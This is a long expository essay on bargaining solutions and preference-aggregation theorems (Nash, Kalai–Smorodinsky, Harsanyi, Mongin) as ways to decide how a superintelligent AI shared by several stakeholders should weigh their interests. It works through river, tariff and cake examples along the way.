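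Where the frontier is smooth, it has only one tangent line at the Nash point. Suppose a tiny step along the frontier from that point lowers the first party's utility by a and raises the second's by b. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gains over the disagreement point. To a first approximation, the step leaves the product of the gains unchanged, so g₂ × a = g₁ × b. It also leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so w₁ × a = w₂ × b. Therefore w₁/w₂ = g₂/g₁, which means each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain.

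We can check this with an example from Kıbrıs's survey. The European Union and a country that wants to join are negotiating over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country may charge on EU goods. Both get a utility of 0 if the talks fail. The EU's utility is 1 − t. The candidate's is √t, which makes it risk-averse, so it would be as happy with a certain tariff of a quarter as with a coin toss between 0 and 1. The Nash rule sets t at one third, for gains of 0.667 for the EU and 0.577 for the candidate. Dividing 1 by each gain gives weights of 1.5 and 1.73, and 1.5 × (1 − t) + 1.73 × √t reaches its maximum at one third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets the tariff at 0.38, which gives both sides 0.62. The ratio of the EU's weight to the candidate's is then about 0.81 to 1, compared with 0.87 to 1 under the Nash rule.

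These weights don't measure how much anybody matters, since putting the candidate's utilities on another scale would change its weight but not the tariff.

Weights can also fail to identify the policy that the bargain selected. In the river example, dividing 1 by each gain gives the countries equal weights. With those weights, power first, the balanced policy and every lottery between them score 12, including the lottery that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule picks. A machine given only the weights could follow them correctly and still run power first, which leaves the downstream country with 2. Where the frontier has a flat stretch like this one, designers would also have to give the machine the agreed policy or a rule for breaking ties.

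### Diffractor's imaginary currency

*Unifying Bargaining Notions* (2022), a two-part series by an author who writes as Diffractor, starts from an outcome and works out the weights it implies. Diffractor wants to find settlements "neutral enough that aliens would probably come up with" them, and invents the word "chaa" for this quality so readers don't confuse it with fairness.

After the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules, the first post describes a rule by Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai for cases where people can pay each other. Alice and Bob sell hot dogs at a beach or an airport. The beach has twice as many customers, Alice sells twice as much as Bob, and if they choose the same place, they each lose half their sales. Together they earn the most if Alice goes to the beach and earns 200 while Bob goes to the airport and earns 50. To decide who should pay whom, the rule splits their situation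 into two games. In the cooperative game, both want the highest total, and each gets half of the 250, or 125. In the competitive game, each wants to do better than the other, so both would go to the beach, where Alice would earn 50 more than Bob. The rule then moves half of that difference, 25, from Bob's share to Alice's, which leaves her with 150 and him with 100. So Alice goes to the beach and pays Bob 50. This result is called the CoCo value, short for cooperation and competition.

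Countries bargaining over an AI may have no currency in which their utilities are comparable, so Diffractor invents one. Near any point on the frontier, the parties can trade utility at some rate. If Bob loses three units when Alice gains one, then one unit of Alice's utility is worth three of Bob's in the invented currency. These exchange rates are the weights of the line that touches the frontier at that point. Diffractor then looks for a point where the CoCo rule requires no payments after everyone's utilities are converted at the local rates.

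In the river example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome fails this test. Prices there are equal, so gains of 6.32 and 5.68 mean that the upstream country owes the downstream one 0.32. Paying this debt moves them along the flat part of the frontier to (6, 6), where the debts are settled. In general, when the parties' only alternative to a deal is a fixed disagreement point, debts are settled at the Nash point, because equal gains in the imaginary currency mean that w₁g₁ = w₂g₂, which is the condition for that point.

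Diffractor found that John Harsanyi had reached the same general solution in a different way in 1963. This solution covers the CoCo value, the Nash solution and the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings according to what each member adds. In the first post, Diffractor doesn't name a single correct rule and is dismissive of Nash's fourth condition. The second post gives the Nash rule better support by deriving it from ideas about trade and money, without using that condition.

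Diffractor doesn't recommend using the general solution, though, because it rewards parties who can hurt each other for finding worse threats. A follow-up, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, looks for alternatives but finds none that Diffractor considers satisfactory. The problem comes from how the solution sets the disagreement point, so it isn't an objection to using the Nash rule with a disagreement point that the parties have fixed in some other way.

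### Objections to each rule

Diffractor objects that the fourth condition ignores how options favouring one side serve as bargaining chips. In a real negotiation, Alice might offer to drop her most selfish proposals if Bob dropped his. Under the Nash rule, Alice could lose all of hers while Bob kept all of his, and she would still get the same outcome as long as it remained available.

Nash replied to this in 1950. If two rational people would settle on a certain bargain from the full list of options, they should also be willing to agree in advance not to pursue some of the others, which leaves them with the shorter list. A commenter on Diffractor's post adds that the condition makes the result less sensitive to how someone happened to define the game. This second reply is strong for a solver like davidad's, because its list of policies depends on which weightings were tried during training.

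The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the opposite weakness. Reading the last row of the table backwards shows that adding the farms-first policy to the list raises the downstream country from 4.50 to 5.68, although the AI will never run that policy. Every stakeholder would therefore have a reason to get extreme policies onto the list. However, the rule gives nobody a reason to fear the discovery of a better compromise, as long as the most each could hope for stays the same. Stakeholders would probably find it easier to add extreme policies to the list than to stop a search for better compromises, which favours the Nash rule here.

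Kıbrıs also reports evidence that negotiators would arrive at the Nash rule by themselves. In a game devised by Eric van Damme, two parties each name a bargaining rule. If the rules disagree, the game removes any outcome that gives a party more than it would get under its own rule, then applies both rules to the remaining outcomes. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. Two very patient parties who take turns making offers also reach the Nash outcome. But these results depend on the details of the game. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norm a society could sustain most easily when people can break it at a cost, and gets Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or an equal split of money, depending on the assumptions.

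With more than two stakeholders, the Nash rule multiplies all their gains, so the outcome depends on who counts as one stakeholder. If the downstream country splits into two provinces with identical preferences, its gain enters the product twice, and the outcome moves from (6, 6) to (4.67, 7). A weighted version of the rule raises each gain to a power, or weight, that represents bargaining strength. Giving each province half the country's weight can undo the effect of the split. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a large enough weight for one party brings back something close to dictatorship. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome doesn't change when the country splits, because the most each province could get is still 9.

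Equal fractions cause a different problem in larger groups. Suppose a third country wants only flood warnings, which every policy can provide in full, while the other two can each get only half of what they hoped for. Holding all three to the same fraction would withhold half the warnings without helping anyone. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) modifies the rule to keep it efficient. The modified rule raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, so the third country gets all its warnings.

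Both rules give less to cautious parties. In the tariff example, each rule would set the tariff at 0.5 if the candidate country were indifferent to risk. Because the country is cautious, the tariff is instead 0.33 or 0.38, depending on the rule. This is reasonable as a prediction, since someone who fears that talks will break down will concede more to prevent it. It is harder to defend as a standard for a shared AI, where a stakeholder might be cautious because it has the most to lose.

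Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, more directly question the common moral reading of the Nash rule, that everyone should keep what they could get alone and share the rest fairly. When they let groups leave as well as individuals, the rule still subtracts what each individual could get alone, but a group's alternative matters only if the deal would otherwise give the group less. If three stakeholders are dividing 12 units and would get nothing alone, each gets 4. If two of them could leave with a total of 7, the split stays the same because they already have 8. If they could leave with 10, the split becomes 5, 5 and 2. Vohra and Ray see this as a more pragmatic principle of moving as close to equality as possible without driving anyone away.

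## What each stakeholder gets if bargaining fails

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both measure gains from the disagreement point, which the river example set at 0 for each country. If the upstream country could instead get 4 by running its own dams without a deal, the Nash rule would maximise (u₁ − 4) × u₂. The balanced policy then scores 2 × 6 = 12, and power first scores 6 × 2 = 12. A fair coin toss between them gives the upstream country an expected 8 and the downstream country an expected 4, so it scores 4 × 4 = 16 and wins. The outcome moves from (6, 6) to (8, 4), even though the dam policies and how each country values them haven't changed. If the upstream country's fallback were 8, the rule would choose power first without a coin toss.

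| Fallback (upstream, downstream) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (6, 6) | (6.32, 5.68) |
| (4, 0) | (8, 4) | (7.56, 4.44) |
| (0, −4) | (8, 4) | (6.96, 5.04) |
| (0, 4) | (4.33, 7.25) | (4.73, 6.95) |

A fallback of (0, −4) could come from a threat. The upstream country's own fallback is no better, but it says it will release floodwater if the talks fail. Under the Nash rule, the threat helps the upstream country exactly as much as a fallback of 4 would. The two countries are dividing a total of 12 on this part of the frontier, and the rule gives them equal gains, so only the difference between their fallbacks affects the split. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the threat helps the upstream country less in this case, but it still helps.

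The choice of fallback matters even when nobody makes threats. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) argues for giving everyone a say in what advanced AI does, partly as a hedge against one mistaken moral theory taking control of everything. In the discussion that followed, John favoured Nash bargaining as the method. A commenter replied with an example in which two groups with different worldviews have to choose between options A and B. One group cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to its amount, and the other cares mainly about what happens nearby.

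| Gains measured from | Option A | Option B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the status quo | (2, 10) | (4, 6) | 20 | 24 |
| the worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | (10,004, 8) | 120,024 | 80,032 |

The Nash rule picks B if the fallback is the status quo and A if it is the worst possible outcome. This is because the rule maximizes the product of the two worldviews' gains over the fallback, and a product depends on the percentage change in each gain. Measured from the status quo, switching from A to B doubles the first worldview's gain and cuts the second's by 40%. Measured from the worst case, the same switch adds 0.02% to the first worldview's gain and cuts the second's by a third. Using the worst case as the fallback therefore removes nearly all of the first worldview's influence over the choice between A and B, because that worldview has far more to lose from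 the worst case.

The commenter had helped build a working moral parliament, a tool for deciding how to spend a budget shared by different worldviews. The builders tried Nash bargaining in it and thought the results were very sensitive to the default. Under plausible defaults, true bargains could be rare, and any worldview for which the default was already good had disproportionate power.

Suppose, for example, that two worldviews can each spend half of a budget alone, which is worth 50 to each, or fund a joint project worth 45 to the first and 80 to the second. If separate spending is the default, the project is blocked because it leaves the first worldview with 45 instead of 50. If the default is a neutral zero, the Nash rule chooses the project, because 45 × 80 is more than 50 × 50, even though the first worldview would do better with its half. The builders ran into both problems. They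 never published a study of defaults, so their finding is an impression from a single tool, but the arithmetic supports it. John agreed that defaults are a problem and expected any workable method to sacrifice somebody or some desirable property.

Another participant asked why a default was necessary when one could maximise total utility instead. Maximising total utility would require a common scale for everyone's utilities. It would also lose the guarantee John liked in the Nash rule, that everybody does at least as well as they would without a deal and so has a reason to take part.

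### Status quo, random dictator or no superintelligence

davidad named no disagreement point in his 2022 design, but the status quo is a natural candidate, since stakeholders compare the solver's policy with it before they vote. His later post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, defines the status quo as the course of events "in which no powerful AI systems take any actions". He uses it there for a different purpose, to penalise plans that change more of the world than they need to.

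A status quo fallback favours whoever is content with the present and carries existing inequalities into the deal. It may also differ from what would happen if talks broke down. In the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one commenter points out that powerful parties compare any deal with what they could take by force. A strong state might prefer to kill the minority that strongly disagrees with it and then negotiate with everyone else. Weak parties can therefore ask for very little before stronger ones prefer coercion.

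Designers can write a gentler fallback into the solver, but they can't make a strong state accept it. If the solver gives that state less than it expects to get by acting alone, the state will stay out of the deal. The disagreement point therefore has to be both an accurate forecast of what happens without a deal and a fair place to start bargaining, and there may be no point that is both.

The random dictator approach tries to provide a fair starting point by ignoring armies and wealth. In the river example, with both fallbacks reset to 0, the upstream country would choose power first and the downstream country would choose farms first. Tossing a coin to decide who chooses gives an expected value of 6 to the upstream country and 5.5 to the downstream one. With that as the disagreement point, both bargaining rules select (6.25, 5.75). Each country gains only 0.25 over the coin toss, so this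 imaginary lottery almost entirely determines the outcome before bargaining starts.

Choosing at random who decides does protect minorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers an AI that always does what a majority prefers. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, the AI hurts the 49% as much as it can. A mild preference is enough because the majority risks nothing by being cruel. If the minority instead had a 49% chance of deciding what the AI does, the majority would give up the idea immediately.

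But choosing a dictator at random also gives a chance of power to people who want to hurt others. Bostrom designed his parliament for moral theories, and someone torn between several theories will rarely find that one demands the torture of another. Among billions of people, though, some will want to torture their neighbours. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1, Hell −100 and nothing 0, and every other dictator would choose Heaven for all, an ordinary person's expected utility from the lottery is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Ordinary people would therefore be better off with nothing than with the lottery, and the 1% could demand every resource in the universe in exchange for not creating Hell.

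A sceptic in the discussion of Cederborg's earlier post thinks this is unlikely to matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and perhaps nobody would still want eternal torture after enough reflection. The sceptic also suggests that minds designed for well-being might feel about as much happiness as suffering, unlike evolved minds, whose worst pain far exceeds their greatest joy. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to an ordinary person, and the 1% could extract very little. Cederborg replies that the rule would still give the most extra influence to whoever most wanted to hurt others, with or without religious fanatics. The sceptic's points reduce the ransom, but few designers would want the future to depend on an estimate of how many sadists there are.

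davidad's limit on the random dictator, that nobody may end up worse off than without superintelligence, puts a floor under the lottery. The lottery is still the disagreement point, but nobody could threaten to torture heretics, because torture would leave the heretics below the floor. The floor makes no difference on the river, where both countries' favourite policies already leave each of them above 0.

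Cederborg doubts that any plan could pass this test for billions of people, because two people are enough to make every plan fail: one who thinks an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI, and one heretic who objects to punishment. A commenter replied that generous compensation can satisfy a fanatic who merely dislikes other people's good fortune. For example, if a machine makes twenty cakes, nine heretics can have one each and the fanatic can have eleven. The commenter later conceded that compensation would not satisfy someone who rejects an AI that spares heretics no matter what they are offered, and suggested that the test should ignore objections to other people being happier.

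That suggestion changes the scheme considerably, because the designers would then decide which preferences count. Without a change like it, a single uncompromising person could leave the solver with no plan to select. The project would then build nothing, and someone else might build a superintelligence without consulting anyone.

### Vanessa Kosoy's two bargains

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, expects an unaligned AI to kill everyone if nobody builds an aligned one, so the natural fallback is extinction. She sketched a scheme based on this fallback in an online discussion in 2021. She wanted an arrangement that nearly everyone, including the key stakeholders, would consider much better than extinction and good enough that nobody would start an AI race or a war to get something better.

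Kosoy's benchmark is a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wishes. Groups who agree on a utopia could share one. The AI could create new people to live there, but it could simulate existing people only with their consent. Kosoy describes this as a lower bound that is easy to imagine, and hopes that bargaining would do better.

In the first version of the scheme, the AI runs one bargain among all users. This guarantees each user only an outcome no worse than death, which is little protection for someone whom millions of people want to see suffer. Kosoy expects the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to give such people better outcomes than the Nash rule would, because it essentially maximises the smallest share anyone gets.

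Suppose 1,000 people hate one notorious man. His life can have any value p from 0, which is no better than death, to 1, a private utopia. Each of the others gets 1 − 0.01p, so they lose at most a hundredth of what they have. The Nash rule maximises p × (1 − 0.01p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves him with about 0.1. With a million enemies, he would get about 0.0001. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets his share equal to theirs, so p = 1 − 0.01p and he gets about 0.99, however many enemies he has. The Nash rule multiplies in each enemy's small loss, and enough small losses outweigh one ruined life. With fewer than 100 enemies, he would get the full 1 under the Nash rule, slightly more than under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

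Kosoy notes that the protection could fail if some users' best possible outcomes were enormously better than other users'. It could also fail because of a single user who sincerely believes that nobody should exist. That user would rank everyone dying above any future with people in it, so no agreement could beat the fallback for all users. Kosoy first suggested filtering out such outliers. Another participant couldn't see a principled way to decide whom to exclude, and expected the strangest moral views to come from intelligent people who had reasoned their way to them.

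Kosoy then proposed a second version, which needs much less filtering. It divides whatever users care about into the experiences of each user and everything else, meaning facts that no user can observe directly. Write xᵢ for user i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ for those of all the other users, and y for everything else. The AI replaces each utility function uᵢ with an altered one:

Dᵢuᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′.

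In words, the AI scores each outcome as though everyone else were having exactly the experiences that user i would like them to have. Kosoy calls this "denosing", since it takes away each user's stake in how other users' lives feel. The AI then proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs a bargain over the altered utilities, with everyone dying as the fallback.
2. It calculates how much the result is worth to each user by their true utility function.
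3. It runs a second bargain over the true utilities, with the values from step 2 as the new fallback.

In the first bargain, the notorious man's 1,000 enemies each get an altered utility of 1 whatever happens to him, because the calculation assumes that he is suffering as they wish. Giving him a full utopia doesn't lower their altered utilities, so he gets one. Measured by true utilities, the result is worth 1 to him and 0.99 to each enemy. These are the utilities they get if the second bargain fails, so his enemies can no longer gain by making him worse off. He keeps his utopia under either bargaining rule.

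The design includes a second bargain because the first also excludes people's good reasons for caring about each other's lives. Kosoy gives the example of two private utopias, each containing something the other owner finds very unpleasant. Suppose each utopia is worth 10 to its owner with the offending feature and 9 without it, and that knowing about the neighbour's feature lowers an owner's utility by 3. The first bargain keeps both features, which leaves each owner with a true utility of 7. In the second, they agree to remove both features and get 9 each.

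Denosing does not change preferences about y, such as a wish that the universe contain no suffering in places nobody will ever see. For extreme cases, Kosoy considers a stronger version that ignores these preferences too. The AI couldn't apply it to everyone, because then nobody's wishes would determine y. A participant warned that applying it to anyone too willing to let everybody die might mean ignoring the preferences of altruists who worry about futures full of suffering. Kosoy was willing to accept this for people who would truly choose extinction over any suffering, and thought there were few of them.

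The separation between one user's experiences and another's can also fail. A user might want an experience that contains a perfect copy of another person in pain. The copy's pain would be part of the first user's experience, which denosing leaves alone, so the first bargain could include it in the fallback. The person copied would be horrified but unable to stop it in the second bargain. Kosoy hoped that a more advanced theory could exclude other users' minds from a user's experience, but admitted that this was unclear. The scheme also assumes that the AI knows what users really want, although they would have reasons to lie. She hoped to reduce this problem by giving each user an AI lawyer.

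A critic who takes utilitarianism seriously found even the benchmark disappointing, because on a linear scale a universe of private utopias might be almost as far from the best possible future as extinction is. Kosoy replied that very few people are utilitarians, and that if most people turned out to be, the bargain would produce a universe that utilitarians would like.

Only people alive when the AI launches would be users. Kosoy argues that the project needs only their consent, and that anyone who wants future people to be treated well already has that wish in their utility function. Suppose that 90% of users wanted to share power with later generations, while 10% refused unless they could keep their own share. Kosoy answered that, roughly speaking, the 10% would keep 10% of the power forever, and that she would accept this to have them join.

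## Why disagreeing stakeholders cannot be merged into one rational agent

Once the stakeholders have struck a bargain, someone has to build a machine that carries it out. The simplest candidate is a single rational agent, with one utility function and one set of probabilities, that always chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. To act for all the stakeholders, it should also prefer one policy to another whenever they all do, a condition called unanimity. Economists have known since the 1950s that such an agent exists if the stakeholders share their probabilities, and since the 1970s that it generally doesn't exist if they don't.

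### When everyone shares the same probabilities

The good news came from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Assume that the stakeholders and the group agent all rank lotteries by expected utility, using the same probabilities. Assume also that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every stakeholder is. Then the agent's utility function, in the compact form that Mongin (1994) gives, must be

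u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are fixed numbers and b is a constant that affects no choice. If the agent must also accept any lottery that everyone finds at least as good as another, no weight can be negative. If a single stakeholder's strict preference settles the matter when nobody objects, every weight must be positive.

To see why in the river example, suppose both countries accept the same forecasts. Because of the indifference condition, the agent's value for a lottery can depend only on the pair of expected utilities it gives the two countries. A coin toss between power first, worth (10, 2), and farms first, worth (2, 9), gives them (6, 5.5). The agent maximises expected utility, so it must value the toss exactly halfway between the two policies. It must likewise value every other lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, and only a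 weighted sum of the two countries' utilities, plus a constant, meets this requirement.

A bargaining rule is not itself an expected-utility maximiser, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When the upstream country's fallback was 4, the power-first and balanced policies each scored 12 under the Nash rule, but a coin toss between them scored 16. An expected-utility maximiser cannot rate a toss between two equally good policies above both. The stakeholders would therefore have to bargain once, before launch, and give the agent the resulting weights.

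Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Peitler and Schlag set them by rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst option is 0 and the best is 1, then adding. The result depends on which options the scale covers. In an example they borrow, someone must choose between two plans for five children. The first gives four of them 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die of an illness. The second gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If the scale covers only these two plans, an extra toy counts as much for each of the four as survival does for the fifth, so the first plan scores 4 and the second scores 1. If the scale covers everything that could conceivably happen, including the death of any of the other four, an extra toy adds very little and the second plan scores higher. The wider scale also deals with the parliamentary model's puzzle about "vastly worse" and "a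 tiny bit better", but someone has to decide what counts as conceivable.

The theorem reached discussions of AI through coherent extrapolated volition. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses it to argue against giving the AI's utility function a separate term for equality, on the grounds that Harsanyi's assumptions are more basic than the intuition behind such a term. That may be right for an AI that weighs everybody's interests using one set of probabilities, but it doesn't settle what to do when people judge the AI's plans by their own probabilities.

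### What different beliefs break

Alice and Bob both prefer a bet on the cake's colour, which gives Alice a red cake and Bob a green one, to an even split. Suppose their robot gives Alice a fixed control weight of k and Bob 1 − k, and looks at the cake before choosing. Whatever the colour, giving Alice the cake scores 30k, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − k). The robot will therefore give Alice a red cake only if k is at least two thirds, and give Bob a green one only if k is at most one third. No fixed weight meets both conditions, and Critch and Russell prove that every policy such a robot could follow is worse than the bet for Alice or for Bob. Giving the robot a different prior belief about the colour wouldn't help, since it already knows the colour when it chooses.

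Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that the trouble is general. They considered procedures for turning the members' beliefs and values into a group decision, and imposed four conditions:

1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
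3. If all the members hold the same beliefs, the group holds them too.
4. The group's decisions are always Pareto optimal.

A procedure can meet all four conditions only if it copies the group's beliefs from one member. This is uncomfortable for AI designers because the first two conditions describe a natural way to divide the work, with one team merging the forecasts and another merging the preference models.

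Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a version of this result for two people in 1989. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the exact conditions. The two people must assign different probabilities to the possible states of the world, and their utility functions must be neither the same nor exact opposites, apart from the choice of scale. How much each person values an outcome must also not depend on which state occurs. Under these conditions, the only rational agent that respects their unanimous strict preferences is a copy of one of them.

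*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) extended the result to any number of people. It covers one set of stakeholders at a time, so a designer can't avoid the result by tailoring the procedure to the people at hand. With three or more stakeholders, the result requires their beliefs and utility functions to be independent, not just different. Beliefs are independent if nobody's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', with negative weights allowed. Utility functions are independent if, for each stakeholder, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that stakeholder has a preference.

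The table gives the results for two versions of unanimity. The weaker version requires the agent to prefer a plan that every stakeholder strictly prefers. The stronger version also requires this preference when some stakeholders strictly prefer the plan and the rest are indifferent.

| What is independent | Weaker unanimity | Stronger unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the agent has one stakeholder's utility function | possible only if all utility functions are the same or exact opposites |
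| Utility functions | the agent has one stakeholder's beliefs | possible only if all beliefs are the same |
| Both | one stakeholder dictates | impossible |

A dictatorship fails the stronger test because an agent that copies Alice is indifferent between two plans whenever she is, even if Bob prefers one of them.

In the middle row, the group adopts the best forecaster's beliefs. Mongin's proof also shows that the agent must then give zero weight to every stakeholder whose beliefs differ from that forecaster's, so this arrangement does not serve everybody's interests.

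### The proof for two people

A plan gives Alice utility x(s) and Bob utility y(s) in each state s, such as "the cake is red". Alice assigns the state probability p(s), Bob assigns it q(s), and the group agent assigns it r(s).

**The agent is rational.** It has one set of probabilities, and it values outcomes the same way in every state. By Harsanyi's theorem, applied to outcomes that are certain, its utility in a state is w·x(s) + v·y(s), where w and v are fixed weights and neither is negative. Its value for the whole plan is therefore

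Σ r(s)[w·x(s) + v·y(s)],

where Σ means adding up over all the states.

**The agent respects unanimity about uncertain plans.** Alice judges the plan by Σ p(s)x(s) and Bob judges it by Σ q(s)y(s). If two plans have the same value for Alice and the same value for Bob, they must have the same value for the agent. Harsanyi's reasoning applies again, so the agent's value must also equal

a·Σ p(s)x(s) + b·Σ q(s)y(s)

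for some fixed a and b. The agent now has two formulas for its value, and they must agree for every plan.

Because the payoffs can vary freely, we can choose a plan that gives Alice 1 in a single state s and gives nothing to anyone otherwise. The two formulas agree on this plan only if r(s)w = a·p(s). If the plan gives the 1 to Bob instead, they agree only if r(s)v = b·q(s).

**Probabilities add up to one.** Adding the first equation over all the states gives w = a, and adding the second gives v = b. So if w is positive, r(s) equals p(s) in every state, and if v is positive, r(s) equals q(s) in every state. Alice and Bob have different probabilities, so w and v can't both be positive. One of them is zero, and the other stakeholder dictates. (If both were zero, the agent would be indifferent to everything.)

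With a and b both set to 1, the agent would have to weigh Alice's interests nine times as heavily as Bob's if the cake is red, and Bob's nine times as heavily as Alice's if it is green, which is impossible with a fixed pair of weights.

The robot can use lotteries to change Alice's utility without changing Bob's, even though there is only one cake and more for Alice usually means less for Bob. An even split is worth 20 to each of them. A lottery that gives Bob the whole cake with a probability of two thirds, and Alice the whole cake otherwise, is still worth 20 to Bob but only 10 to Alice.

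### How far the result reaches

Three disagreeing stakeholders can sometimes be merged into one rational agent where two could not. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a dry year a probability of 40%, and Carol gives it 60%. Alice and Bob each care only about their own income, while Carol cares about the total of their two incomes. If we add the three expected utilities, each pound of Alice's income in a dry year gets a weight of 0.4 from Alice and 0.6 from Carol, for a total of 1. In a wet year the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which also add to 1, and the same holds for Bob's income. The sum therefore behaves like a single agent who cares about total income and thinks dry and wet years are equally likely. This agent respects unanimity, and no stakeholder is a dictator.

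The compromise works because Carol has no interests of her own. If she also had an income that only she cared about, it would have a weight of 0.6 in a dry year and 0.4 in a wet one, and no single belief would fit all three incomes. Countries and companies nearly always have interests that nobody else shares, such as filling their own treasuries, so designers shouldn't rely on the exception.

Merging is more promising when stakeholders want almost the same things but hold different beliefs, a case covered in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025). If Alice's and Bob's utilities for any outcome differ by at most ε, an ordinary rational agent with Alice's utilities and the average of their beliefs can represent them both with only a small error. The expected utility it computes for any option is within ε/2 of the equal-weight average of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities.

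The damage from different beliefs also depends on the choices the agent faces. Suppose the robot gives Alice and Bob equal weights and thinks both colours equally likely, so it halves the cake. With their original beliefs, both would prefer the bet. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and both would prefer the even split. The theorems guarantee that there is some conceivable pair of plans where the agent prefers one and everyone it serves prefers the other, but not that the agent will ever face that pair. A household robot might never face it, but a very powerful AI would have far more plans to choose from, including ones that amount to enormous bets.

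### Letting values depend on the state

The proof fails if the weights w and v can change from state to state, because the equations become r(s)w(s) = a·p(s) and r(s)v(s) = b·q(s), which always have a solution. Mongin shows that adding up the stakeholders' expected utilities, with any positive weights, then gives a group agent that satisfies every version of unanimity.

If the weights can depend on the cake's colour, the robot's choices no longer determine what it believes. Suppose the robot thinks both colours equally likely. It can produce the bet by giving Alice a weight of 1.8 and Bob 0.2 if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. A robot that thinks red has an 80% chance can produce the same bet with weights of 1.125 for Alice and 0.125 for Bob if the cake is red, and 0.5 and 4.5 if it is green. The two robots would agree about every plan, so their actions could not reveal their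 different beliefs. Mongin thinks a theory this permissive is no longer a theory of rational belief. It is also a strange account of what Alice and Bob want, since neither of them cares about the colour.

Sometimes values depend on the state. Money may be worth less to someone who is about to die, for example, and similar cases are common in insurance. Economists have therefore looked for ways to allow for this while still identifying a person's beliefs. One method asks which plans the person would choose if they held some other, stated probabilities, and uses the answers to separate values from beliefs. Mongin found that the impossibility then still applies within any group of states where the stakeholders' utility functions are independent. The agent's relative probabilities for those states must come from one stakeholder. He imagines an adventurous and a quiet holidaymaker who want different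 activities in good weather and don't care what they do in bad weather. Only disagreement about the relative probabilities of different kinds of good weather would make it hard to merge them into one agent.

*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) likewise finds that a compromise between two people exists only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities depend on the state in a way that an observer can identify.

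### Loosening what counts as rational

Another approach is to require less of the agent's reasoning. The standard theory includes the sure-thing principle, under which a comparison of two plans ignores any state where both have the same result. Zuber (2015) dropped this principle in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* and still found that stakeholders cannot be merged into one rational agent unless they all follow the standard theory and share the same beliefs.

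Credal sets help more, which matters for the Open Agency Architecture because its world models use them. Someone with a credal set considers one plan at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. Often neither plan passes this test, and the person has no firm view. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) restates a theorem that Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved in 2016 for such stakeholders when their utility functions are independent. The agent's utility must again be a weighted sum of theirs, and its credal set must lie inside the credal set of every stakeholder with a positive weight. The agent can therefore serve everybody if at least one distribution is plausible to all of them.

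Suppose Alice puts the chance of a red cake between 60% and 90%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 70%. An agent that uses 65%, which is in both ranges, can give weight to both people. This is possible because people with vague beliefs share fewer firm preferences. At 60%, the bet is worth only 18 to Alice, so she no longer firmly prefers it to an even split, and the agent can halve the cake without overruling her. If Bob's range stopped at 50%, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and the agent would have to give Alice or Bob zero weight.

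Recent work has made this way out narrower. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, objects in effect to the sharp edge of a credal set, where 70% is fully plausible and 71% is out of the question. In his model, each stakeholder i has a function cᵢ(p) that is 0 for the distributions they find most plausible and rises as a distribution becomes less plausible to them. A plan f is at least as good as g if, for every distribution p,

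(expected utility of f under p) + cᵢ(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

The less plausible a distribution is, the more f may lose under it. Nakamura proves that respecting unanimity forces the agent's function to be at least as large as each stakeholder's function multiplied by that stakeholder's weight. The agent must find some distribution most plausible, and its function is 0 at that distribution, so the function of every stakeholder with a positive weight must be 0 there too. If Alice's single best guess is 70% and Bob's is 69%, no distribution is most plausible to both, so at least one of them must get zero weight, however open-minded they both are about the alternatives.

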